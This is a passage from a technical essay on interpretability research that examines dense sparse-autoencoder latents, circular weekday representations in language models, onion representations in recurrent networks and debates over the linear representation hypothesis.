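A single latent could replace the pair if the SAE's bias moved to one end of the line, but that is usually a worse solution. If s is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the single latent has an average value of 1 and the pair a combined average of 0.5, so a penalty on the sum of latent values is half as large for the pair. The pair can also be better when training limits the number of active latents. Suppose s follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and only half of the tokens may have an active latent. The pair can stay off for the half nearest the middle, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.07, while the single latent has to stay off for the lower half, which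 leaves 0.18. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, also attributes the pairs to the training objective, using an exactly solvable model in which all the data lie on one line.

The pairing therefore comes from the SAE, but the line that a pair spans comes from the network. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* supports this by reporting that SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but different dense latents inside it. The sparsity penalty explains why the dense latents vary. If two features at right angles are each active on 5% of tokens, latents aligned with them give an L0 of 0.10. Latents rotated by 45 degrees give 0.195, because both must be active whenever either feature is present, so training favours the aligned ones. If both features are active on every token, the aligned and rotated latents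 both give an L0 of 2, so the sparsity penalty does not favour the aligned ones.

The same workshop paper reports that the two latents of a pair are never active together. This counts against Gao and colleagues' explanation, since one latent can cancel another's false activations only if both are active on the same token.

The toy model produces opposite pairs too, but there two separate features share one axis because they are rarely active together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on such a model and found that a single latent stood for the shared axis. It was active for one feature and never for the other, though a comparison that ignored signs counted both features as recovered. A dense pair in a language model is the reverse case, two latents for one line, so it does not confirm the toy model's pairs. (The contrast is not absolute. Two features that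 never occur together can share a line without any interference, and in the activation vectors they look just like one signed quantity.)

### What the dense latents do

Sun and colleagues next asked what the dense latents represent. They took dense latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and used automated tests to sort them into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
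|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in a particular text | More than 75% of steering changes go the right way |
| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect which token the model predicts | More than 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in the ten weakest output directions |
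| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or most suppressed share an initial |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as against function words | Word type predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

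Some of these properties are clearly not rare. Every token has a position, and predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the token is. The layers where each class appears also make sense. Latents for sentence and paragraph position and for word type are mostly in early layers, context-binding latents are in the middle, and the alphabet latents become dense only in the last layer, just before the model outputs a token.

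An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), reported that dense latents line up with the principal directions of variance. The longer study found this only partly true. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the first five. Changing L0 or the dictionary size did not remove this pair or add many more like it. So most dense latents in these SAEs are not the principal-component solution that Gao and colleagues found at high k.

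Context-binding latents are mid-layer latents that stay active over long stretches of text and whose apparent meaning changes from one text to another. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test this, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and had it write three continuations, one unaltered and one steered towards each latent of a pair. To steer, they removed the activation vector's component along the pair's line and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its strength in that passage. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the phrases that had activated one latent, closer to those that had activated the other, or unclear. The researchers counted how often steering changed the verdict and what share of those changes went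 the intended way. For two of the pairs they illustrate, the shares were 81.5% and 76.5%.

In the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the example phrases came from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a slot that holds the current topic, but concede that it might instead encode one abstract property that is hard to describe. The rise in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation naturally resembles phrases from its own passage. If the slot interpretation is correct, these latents raise a problem besides density, because the direction's meaning depends on the text and so does not fit the definition of a feature as a fixed property of the input.

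**Nullspace latents.** At the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions hardly change those scores, yet activation vectors have a large component along them. Sun and colleagues therefore expected an SAE to use dense latents to reconstruct that component. In the SAE they tested, only 0.4% of latents had more than 0.2 of their encoder's length in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Of these, 75% were dense, and those made up 40% of the SAE's dense latents.

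Earlier work had linked these weak directions to how the model controls its confidence. Before the unembedding, the model rescales each activation vector to a standard length. If half of the squared length lies in directions that don't affect the scores, the part that does affect them shrinks to 71% of the size it would otherwise have. The differences between scores shrink too, which makes the predicted probabilities more even. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so removing the component that doesn't affect the scores should lower it. Sun and colleagues removed the component along each nullspace latent's direction and compared the effect on entropy with that of 50 randomly chosen latents. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect. Removing the most influential one lowered entropy, and the effect shrank considerably when they held the rescaling factor fixed, as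 the proposed mechanism implies. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

The entropy experiment is the best evidence in the study that a dense latent corresponds to something the network uses, because it intervenes on the model, has a control group, and tests the mechanism as well as the outcome.

### The dense latents without an explanation

Sun and colleagues classified fewer than half of the dense latents, which they call their most notable limitation. The share also depends on cutoffs that they chose for illustration. A few latents passed two tests, and they assigned these by an order of priority. Apart from the antipodality results, nearly all of the analysis covers one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

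They also warn that the latents may span the right subspace along the wrong axes, as the 45-degree example would lead one to expect. Latents that track sentences are hard to tell apart from latents that track paragraphs, and the researchers suggest that some may be mixtures of two related features. This limits what an SAE can show about dense features even if the features are real, because it can find the space they occupy without finding the features themselves. The unexplained remainder could therefore contain meaningful features seen along the wrong axes, sums of rare features, or artefacts after all. (Whether dense structure also contributes to the part of the activation vector that SAEs never rebuild is a matter for a later section.)

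### Could superposition have predicted dense features?

In the toy model, when feature i is active with value xᵢ, it adds a false reading of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢ to feature j. The mean square of this false reading is (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² times the mean of xᵢ², which is proportional to how often feature i is active. At the same overlap, a feature active on half of all tokens causes 500 times as much squared interference as one active on 0.1%, before the ReLU and bias filter any of it out. Training can reduce the loss by turning the other features' directions away from the frequent feature, which gets its own dimension if it is important enough. The 2022 experiments with dense data and with features of unequal frequency agree with this prediction.

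In a language model, this implies that the dense subspace should overlap little with the directions of rare features. The pressure is stronger when the dense quantity is signed, because a rare feature whose direction overlaps with its line, positively or negatively, then has a falsely positive readout on about half of the tokens. If the quantity were never negative, the ReLU would remove the interference from a negative overlap. Suppose the dense quantity is spread evenly between −1 and 1 on every token, and a rare feature has values between 0 and 1 on a share q of tokens. If c is the overlap and there is no bias, representing the rare feature gives a lower loss than leaving it out only when c² is less than about 2q. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, c must be below 0.014. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so training would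 have to give this feature a smaller overlap than random placement typically would.

A negative bias relaxes the limit considerably because it can push the false readings below zero, though it also makes the rare feature's reading slightly too low. The toy model therefore predicts a tendency rather than an exact figure.

Keeping the dense subspace separate would also leave most of the dimensions for other latents. Sun and colleagues' shares for alphabet latents imply about 105 dense latents in the last layer's SAE, so the dense subspace has at most 105 of the 2,304 dimensions. Fitting the other 16,000 or so directions into the remaining dimensions would raise Shi and colleagues' lower bound on their total squared overlap by about 6%.

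This suggests measuring how much of each sparse latent's direction lies in the dense subspace. A random direction has on average 4.6% of its squared length in a 105-dimensional subspace of that layer, and the directions of sparse latents should have less. Sun and colleagues did not report this measurement. They compared the dense subspaces of different layers and found that the early layers share one and the middle layers share another. Their test for nullspace latents comes closer, since it covers all latents, but a random direction has only about 0.07 of its length in ten given dimensions and would also fall below the 0.2 cutoff. These studies therefore leave the prediction open. If sparse latents overlapped with the dense subspace as much as random directions do, either the toy model's account of frequent features would not carry over to language models or many dense latents would be sums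 of rare features.

### The four questions for dense latents

Elhage and colleagues claimed in 2022 only that many features seem to be sparse, so a few dense ones don't contradict what they published. The stronger expectation of sparsity came from work with SAEs. SAE training rewards sparse latents, and users hoped to find a network's features that way.

Gao and colleagues, in their explanation of the opposite pairs, attributed the problem to the SAE, as did the Google DeepMind researchers with their frequency penalty. Neither group revised assumption 3. Sun and colleagues did, proposing that most features are rare but some are not. The evidence on rotated axes also weakens assumption 7, because an SAE can recover a dense subspace without recovering the features in it.

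The revision made new predictions. If the dense signals belong to the network, deleting their subspace should prevent new dense latents from forming, and some dense latents should have effects that fit a known mechanism. Combined with the toy model, the revision also predicts that sparse latents avoid the dense subspace.

Sun and colleagues confirmed the predicted effect of deletion at one layer and found a few latents that affect entropy as expected. Both predictions were risky enough to count as new facts in Lakatos's sense. But they follow from the claim that the activation vectors contain dense signals, so someone who rejected superposition could have made them too. The prediction about overlap does depend on superposition, but it has not yet been confirmed. The revision has therefore added to what researchers know about language models, but so far it has given little support to the superposition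 programme itself.

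## Days of the week on a circle

Under assumption 4, "Monday" and "Tuesday" should each have their own direction. But in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the seven days arranged in calendar order around a circle in three language models, and argued that the circle is a single two-dimensional feature.

A circle of days doesn't by itself contradict assumption 4. The toy model arranged five features in a pentagon, and seven features that never occur together would fit into a plane in the same way. Neighbouring days in a regular heptagon are 51.4 degrees apart, so when Monday is active, Sunday and Tuesday each have a readout of 0.62 and the other days have less. A bias of −0.62 leaves only Monday with a positive readout, of 0.38, so later layers could read seven one-dimensional features from the plane without interference. Engels and colleagues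 therefore needed a criterion, in addition to a plot of the circle, to show that the days form a single feature.

### When a feature cannot be split

"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" defines a feature as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is active on those inputs. It is reducible if rotating and shifting the space can split its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that amount to separate features.

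The parts can be separate because they are independent, so knowing a doesn't help in guessing b. Under the definition, such a feature is separable, and the suggested example is the latitude and longitude of places. The parts can also be separate because the points fall into two groups that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Under the definition, this is a mixture, and the example is a feature for the breed of a dog, with one axis per breed.

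Points spread evenly around a circle can't be split into two independent quantities, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possibilities for its vertical position, however the circle is rotated. Nor does any sizeable part of the circle lie on a line, since a straight line meets it in at most two points. A ring of four equally common points is different, because they form the corners of a square and can be split into two independent yes-or-no quantities, measured along its sides.

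Real activation vectors never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two tests with two scores:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the separability index. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the minimum is taken over all ways of rotating and dividing the feature. M is the mixture index, which for a feature in a plane is the largest share of points that lie close to one straight line, where v and c define the line and ε is the tolerance. A feature that is hard to split has a high S and a low M.

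The strict definition handles weekdays awkwardly, because it always counts seven exact points as a mixture. Any two of them lie on a line that misses the other five, so they form a separate lower-dimensional group. If the days are equally common, M is at least 2/7, or about 0.29, however small the tolerance. For an evenly filled circle, M shrinks towards zero with the tolerance. Engels and colleagues point out that the softened definition doesn't require anything to lie between the days, but that intermediate points would lower M. Whether the week is one feature therefore depends partly on whether the circle has anything on it besides the seven points.

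### Searching the clusters

Each latent of an SAE has one direction, so an SAE is likely to cover a circle with several latents whose directions are similar (the section on dictionary size discusses how many). Engels and colleagues based a search method on this. They grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activation vectors using only one group at a time, and plotted the rebuilt vectors along their principal components.

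In layer 7 of GPT-2 small they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, an open model, they found circles for the days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first tracked how strongly the whole group was active.

The researchers had picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, and used them to check the two scores. Ranking the 1,000 clusters by the product of S and 1 − M put the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A second way of combining the scores put the months 105th. So the scores are good enough to produce a shortlist, but a person still has to look at it.

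One co-author of the study later wrote that, of about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, only the days and the months seemed clearly interesting. Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few. Multi-dimensional features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to find them, or people may not recognise them. The search projected each cluster onto planes, so it would have missed any structure that was not recognisable in those projections. If multi-dimensional features are rare, assumption 4 is nearly right, with a few exceptions, but this study could not establish whether they are.

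### Moving a model from one day to another

Engels and colleagues then asked whether the models use the circles to do arithmetic. They wrote 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 like "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give (7 and 12).

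For the intervention, they fitted a plane in which the activation vectors of the starting day came as close as possible to a circle. They then moved the point for one day to the position of another. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions, so that the model could not recover the original day from elsewhere.

In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, replacing only the part of the activation in the circle's plane changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. It usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components, a larger space that contains the plane. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question.

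At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to the questions themselves. Moving the point within the SAE plane left the score of the original answer 2.01 below that of the new one on average, against 2.58 for the fitted plane. When the same two planes from layer 8 were used at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane left the two answers level. The SAE was not trained on these questions, yet its cluster gave a plane that the model uses, which is evidence for assumption 7 in at least this case.

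This experiment is weaker evidence against assumption 4, because exchanging Monday's point for Thursday's should change the answer whether the model has one circular feature or seven separate features in one plane. Engels and colleagues also tried points off the circle, at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to twice the circle's radius, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position, so the results could not show whether a point between two days means something in between.

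A model that represents the day on a circle could add days by rotating the circle, as small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do, or it could read the day from the circle and do the addition some other way. A 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions about adding days.

### What "linear" was supposed to mean

The paper's original title provoked an argument, because the circle lies in a plane and a plane is linear. Engels and colleagues agreed. In a later version they explained that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. The version published at ICLR 2025 is titled "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear".

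Their replacement for the superposition hypothesis keeps the sum and changes what goes into it:

x = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ

Here x is the activation vector, fᵢ is a short list of numbers giving feature i's position in its own space, and the matrix Vᵢ places that space in the layer. As before, there are many more features than dimensions, the features are rarely active, and their spaces are nearly at right angles. If every feature has one dimension, this is the old hypothesis. The new hypothesis also requires that the features cannot be split and that the values of features active together are independent.

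Engels and colleagues call their version of the superposition hypothesis stricter than the old one, since lines can describe any plane and whatever fits the new version therefore fits the old one. That is fair, but it also means the circle does not refute the old version, which can describe the weekday plane as two one-dimensional features at right angles. The circle is evidence against the hope that each of those axes means something on its own.

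Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024. He conceded that the 2022 definition had mixed up two claims, and he kept the claim that features add but dropped the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. He said "linear" should mean that the vectors of features present together add up, and that a feature's vector gets longer but keeps its direction when the feature is present more strongly.

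On this definition, a multi-dimensional feature is a bundle of rays from a common zero point. Moving out along a ray changes how strongly the feature is present, and moving from one ray to another changes what it means. Olah thought that most interpretability work could accommodate such features with little change. But if networks did not add and scale in this way, "it's back to the drawing board". In Lakatos's terms, he was placing the claim that networks add and scale in this way in the programme's hard core.

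He also considered requiring that a linear readout recover a feature's strength, apart from some noise, but did not settle the question. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) has since treated the two ideas separately, calling them linear representation and linear accessibility.

Olah wasn't confident that his definitions would last. He recommended Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how definitions change in mathematics. It follows an imaginary class discussing the claim that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some pupils want to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude frames. Lakatos calls this monster-barring and disapproves of it. He preferred to find the step in the proof that fails for the frame and add the missing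 condition to the theorem.

Olah's redefinition instead turned the circle from an exception to the linear representation hypothesis into an instance of it. The new definition rules out features whose meaning changes as their vectors get longer, so the change is not ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense. Olah also named an observation that would help decide whether the days are one feature or several.

Not all researchers have accepted the new wording. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, still list circular days and months among the counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, which claims that all features are linear directions. The weak version claims only that some are, and they point out that it is very hard to refute because no counterexample can overturn it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes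 the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family".

### Midnight on Tuesday

Olah asked what distinguishes a multi-dimensional feature from a collection of one-dimensional ones, and suggested continuity. If a network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature.

The later version of the paper by Engels and colleagues, which cites his reply, contains a very similar test. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activation vectors in the weekday plane. The vectors for early phrases lay towards the previous day, and those for late phrases towards the next day. Results were similar with "morning" and "evening", and they concluded that the model can place intermediate times correctly on the circle.

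*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested the same idea at greater length, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model read sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. Early times shifted the activation vector towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so midnight would need a shift of 22 to 30 degrees if it lay halfway between them. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those caused by clock times.

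The model does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. The activation vectors varied most along a direction that corresponded mainly to clock time and was at 88 degrees to that plane.

Gupta and colleagues also took sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the weekday's activation vector halfway along the circle to the next or the previous day. If the midpoint meant midnight, the predicted hour should have changed, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. Moving the vector the same distance along the off-circle direction that separates late from early changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other, which shows that the intervention can change the predicted hour.

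Like time of day, doubt about which day it is might place an activation vector between two days. Gupta and colleagues used sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the two days became equally likely, the vector moved inwards along the line from the centre to one of them, ending 21% to 27% closer to the centre. It then moved outwards along the other day's line as the wording came to favour that day, rather than travelling round the circle. For neighbouring days, the two lines are too close together to separate cleanly.

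They also checked whether any vectors lay in the gaps between days. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from ordinary web pages, each ending in the name of a day. At first the plane looked full, because the vectors for a single day typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days (0.90). They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days, which gave seven vectors with the same preceding text, and subtracted the average of the seven from each.

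After the average was subtracted, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the vectors collapsed into seven clusters. Context had been shifting all seven days together. The subtraction would not have hidden a rotation, because turning the circle about its centre does not move the average. Even if all the remaining scatter were movement round the circle, it would come to only about 13 degrees.

The last piece of evidence is the network's response to small changes in its activations. Earlier work had suggested that the activation vectors a network normally produces lie in regions where small changes have little effect on later layers, separated by more sensitive zones. Gupta and colleagues moved the activation vector round the circle at layer 2 and measured how much the vector at layer 28 changed. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, each centred on a day and extending outwards like a spoke. As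 the layer 2 vector moved steadily round the circle, the layer 28 vector changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

Sensitivity along the circle was 3.7 times as high between the days as at the days in Llama, and 6.7 times as high in Mistral. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, sensitivity was higher between the days only along the circle, with a ratio of 1.34.

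Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this is the weakest part of the case. Nobody yet knows why such regions arise or whether low sensitivity reliably marks them. The model's scores for the seven day names, each a separate token, account for much of the pattern, though a fainter version remains when those tokens are excluded. Moving the vector at layer 28 instead of layer 2 gave a smooth response, which agrees with a 2026 study by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered close to the output and found smooth changes in behaviour. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between layers to the amount of computation remaining. After layer 28 the vector turns almost directly into scores, so moving it along a smooth path makes the scores change smoothly, whatever the points on the path mean.

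The circle is real, since the days lie in a plane in calendar order and Engels and colleagues' interventions on that plane still work. But the experiments undermine the interpretation of the arcs between the days as a scale of time, or of anything else Gupta and colleagues looked for. The evidence against that interpretation is stronger than the earlier study's evidence for it, because the experiments compared the shifts with controls and tested whether the model uses them.

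Gupta and colleagues don't show that every curved feature can be broken down this way. They chose the days of the week because that example is the best studied, but the names of the days are already discrete. They leave colours and quantities, which vary continuously, for later work. An obvious next candidate would be the spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition, which the survey by Lee and colleagues lists as found in three language models.

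### Onions

Olah's other test concerned networks whose representations do not add and scale. One month after his reply, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) described a network in which part of a vector's meaning depends on its size.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, which it updates at each step. Csordás and colleagues used a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), and trained it to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The GRU updates its state by the rule

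hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜuₜ

where uₜ is the new information and zₜ, the gate, has values between 0 and 1 that decide how much of it gets in. The networks had states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions and all of them learned the task, the smallest with 95% accuracy.

The researchers expected a linear solution, with a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. To test this, they looked for a rotation of the state that would let them replace the symbol at one position by swapping only that position's dimensions. When this failed for the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

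That also failed for the two smallest networks, and Csordás and colleagues then examined the gates. In a large network, different gates closed sharply at different moments, which stored each symbol in its own dimensions. In a small network, all the gates closed together and gradually, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the last. They call this an onion representation. To change symbol A into symbol B at position j, they added a learned difference between the two symbols, multiplied by a factor that depends on j.

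| Share of interventions that worked | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

An onion with a single dimension shows why no direction can isolate a symbol. Suppose there are two symbols, plus and minus. The first symbol adds 1 or −1 to the state, and the second adds ¼ or −¼. The four possible sequences give these states:

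| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| minus, minus | −1.25 |
| minus, plus | −0.75 |
| plus, minus | 0.75 |
| plus, plus | 1.25 |

The second symbol alternates between minus and plus up the line, so no cutoff separates the two. The only way to read it is to work out the first symbol, subtract it and look at what is left, which gives the onion its name.

The contributions in this example still add up, but the scaling rule fails, because a plus at a quarter of the strength means "plus in second place" rather than "a weaker plus in first place". The onion therefore violates Olah's revised definition, although it satisfies the half that he and others stress most. If assumption 1 is only about addition, the onion does not contradict it.

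The evidence for onions is good but incomplete. The small networks had to store 270 combinations (30 symbols in nine positions) in 48 or 64 dimensions, which is the kind of shortage that superposition is supposed to solve. But the searches looked for subspaces at right angles, so they would also have failed on a network that stored the combinations along overlapping directions. The onion intervention is not enough on its own, because it also works on large networks that have separate subspaces. The case for onions in the smallest networks depends on combining the intervention with the pattern of the gates.

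Whether anything similar happens in a language model is unknown. Lee and colleagues list onions for GRUs only, and the language-model entries that remain are chiefly circles and spirals, which Olah's definition can admit. Csordás and colleagues' own results suggest why onions might be scarce there, since networks with enough room for the task learned linear subspaces. (A language model has thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so this is no guarantee.)

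A failed search for a direction is poor evidence of an onion, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readouts instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In the GRUs with 256 dimensions, changing the feature from single symbols to pairs had much the same effect.

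### The four questions for the weekday circle

The 2022 definition states the expectation, but Bricken and colleagues speculated about feature manifolds in 2023, before anyone had plotted the days. The circle therefore contradicted the programme's written definition more than its researchers' beliefs.

Researchers revised the fourth assumption. Engels and colleagues generalised it, and Olah removed it from the meaning of "linear". Nobody blamed the SAEs, and the interventions suggest that the SAEs had found the right plane.

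The revisions led to several new predictions. Engels and colleagues' hypothesis implies that features active together have independent values. Their two scores measure whether a cluster splits, not whether different clusters are independent, so that claim remains open. Olah's definition implies that a weaker version of a feature lies on the same ray, closer to zero. Weekday sentences that express doubt fit this prediction, but seven separate one-dimensional features would fit it too, so the result does not favour the revision. Only continuity would have distinguished the two accounts. It seemed to hold in 2024 but failed under controls in 2026, at least for the days.

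In Lakatos's terms, the revision was theoretically progressive but has so far not been empirically progressive. Finding a feature that varies continuously could change that.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, the days of the week no longer require the revision, because seven rays in one plane, with only one active at a time, are compatible with assumption 4 as it stood in 2022. But the calendar order is a problem for assumption 5. It is harder to reconcile with the toy model, where a feature's meaning does not affect which features become its neighbours.

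## Related features that point in related directions

Under assumption 5, a direction's position matters only through interference, so nothing favours putting Tuesday next to Monday. When the days are equally common, swapping any two leaves the toy model's loss unchanged. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and only one is the calendar order. Twelve months can be arranged in nearly 20 million. Yet language models from different developers repeatedly learn the calendar order.

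### Neighbours with related meanings

SAE researchers had already noticed something similar. Bricken and colleagues mapped the 4,096 latents of their main SAE together with the 512 latents of a smaller one, using UMAP, which places points on a page so that each stays near the points closest to it in the original space. On such maps, latents with related meanings form clusters. Where a small SAE has one general latent, a larger one also tends to have several specific latents whose directions lie close together. The next section covers how this affects the number of features.

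If directions overlapped only because there were too few dimensions, a latent's neighbours would be accidental and the clusters would mean nothing. The maps need cautious reading, though, because UMAP works from nearest neighbours and can draw clear clusters even when related directions are only slightly closer than unrelated ones. Clusters of split latents might also come from the SAE rather than the network. The calendar order is safer evidence, because Gupta and colleagues obtained their ring by averaging the model's activation vectors for each day, without an SAE.

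### Rebuilding an activation space from descriptions

Jake Mendel set out the problem in June 2024, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. (Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation based in London.) He starts from a test of understanding. Someone who understands an activation space should be able to describe it in terms that a second person also understands, and the second person should be able to build an equivalent space from the description alone. With an SAE, the description would go roughly like this:

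1. Here is a list of 100 million features, each explained in words.
2. An activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features that are present.
3. Put the directions wherever you like, as long as they are nearly at right angles.

Mendel concedes that SAEs leave a reconstruction error and that the verbal explanations are often poor. He argues that even if better SAEs solved both problems, the rebuilt space would still be deficient because the third instruction discards information. In that space, Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

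The first person could send the SAE's decoder matrix, which lists every direction, but Mendel calls this breaking the rules. Nobody understands what the matrix contains, and sending the network's own weights would also let the second person rebuild the space.

He suspected that meaningful geometry was everywhere. He thought researchers had found circles first because a circle fits on a flat plot and because earlier work on networks trained to do modular addition had taught them to look for circles. Engels and colleagues found few interesting clusters in their search, which gives some reason for doubt, but they also relied on people looking at flat plots.

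The argument gives good support for the claim that the arrangement has structure, but weaker support for the claim that the structure matters to the network. If later layers only need to tell the seven days apart, a ring with the days in scrambled order would work just as well once those layers were adjusted to it. Mendel's test requires a space that works equally well, so calendar order alone doesn't show that the description fails.

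He saw three possible outcomes. There might be no general theory, only a separate explanation for each circle, tetrahedron or cluster. He found this plausible but thought it far too early to settle for it. Researchers might instead add to superposition a theory of how feature directions are arranged. The closest thing to one was Anthropic's idea of a tree of general and specific features, built by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, but a tree does not easily explain why some features form a circle. Or a new theory might replace superposition and also explain why SAEs work as well as they do.

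Mendel gave "quite substantial probability" to replacement, and supported it with a second thought experiment about a space in which the distance between two sentences always matches the difference in their meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie close to sentences about other blue things and about other boats. An SAE might do well on this space by finding a "blue" latent and a "boat" latent, although the space was never built out of such features. The clusters would result from how the world is and how distance in the space reflects meaning.

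### Two kinds of correlation

Mendel had anticipated the defence that the description could include the correlations between features and leave the rest of the arrangement random. A reader pointed out in the comments that the correlations between all pairs of directions fix everything about an arrangement except its overall rotation. For example, the ring of seven days can be redrawn from the 21 angles between them. A defender of superposition could therefore say that the circles and clusters are "just" correlations.

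The reader found this defence weak. On their reading, the superposition hypothesis says that the total interference a feature suffers matters, but not which other features cause it. The circles and maps had largely falsified that version. A later reviewer of the post made the same complaint about Mendel's concession, calling it "giving the entire game away" because the correlations contain all the interesting parts.

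They are right if "correlations" means the overlaps between directions. For the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, a table of these overlaps would contain 8.4 million numbers, four times as many as the decoder matrix. Using this table to explain how the directions are arranged would only restate the arrangement.

"Related" can also refer to how often two features occur together in text, which can be counted without looking inside the network. A rule that predicted the features' directions from those counts would explain the directions, and it could turn out to be wrong.

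### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues had a rough version of such a rule in 2022. They ran some experiments in which linked features were always active together and others in which they were never active together.

| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, partners always active together | 2 | Partners at right angles |
| Two pairs, partners never active together | 2 | Partners in opposite directions |
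| Three pairs, partners always active together | 2 | Partners side by side |

The toy model doesn't put correlated features in opposite directions because of how it computes the readout. When two features are active together, a negative overlap lowers both readouts, which should be positive, and the ReLU cannot correct this. A positive overlap raises both, and a negative bias can remove some of the excess.

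When the features were less sparse, the network merged correlated pairs. If it had room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it stored their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and dropped the difference between them. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when each was active on less than about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged once each was active on about 25%. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the first few principal components, are complementary strategies that trade off against each other.

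The 2022 toy model results partly anticipate the clusters. The toy model places correlated features side by side only when it has no room to keep them at right angles. Features with related meanings often occur together, and a language model presumably has too little room for all its features, so related features should end up side by side. But when the toy model had two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, it kept the features within each set nearly at right angles. The results would therefore have been compatible with either the presence or absence of clusters in a language model.

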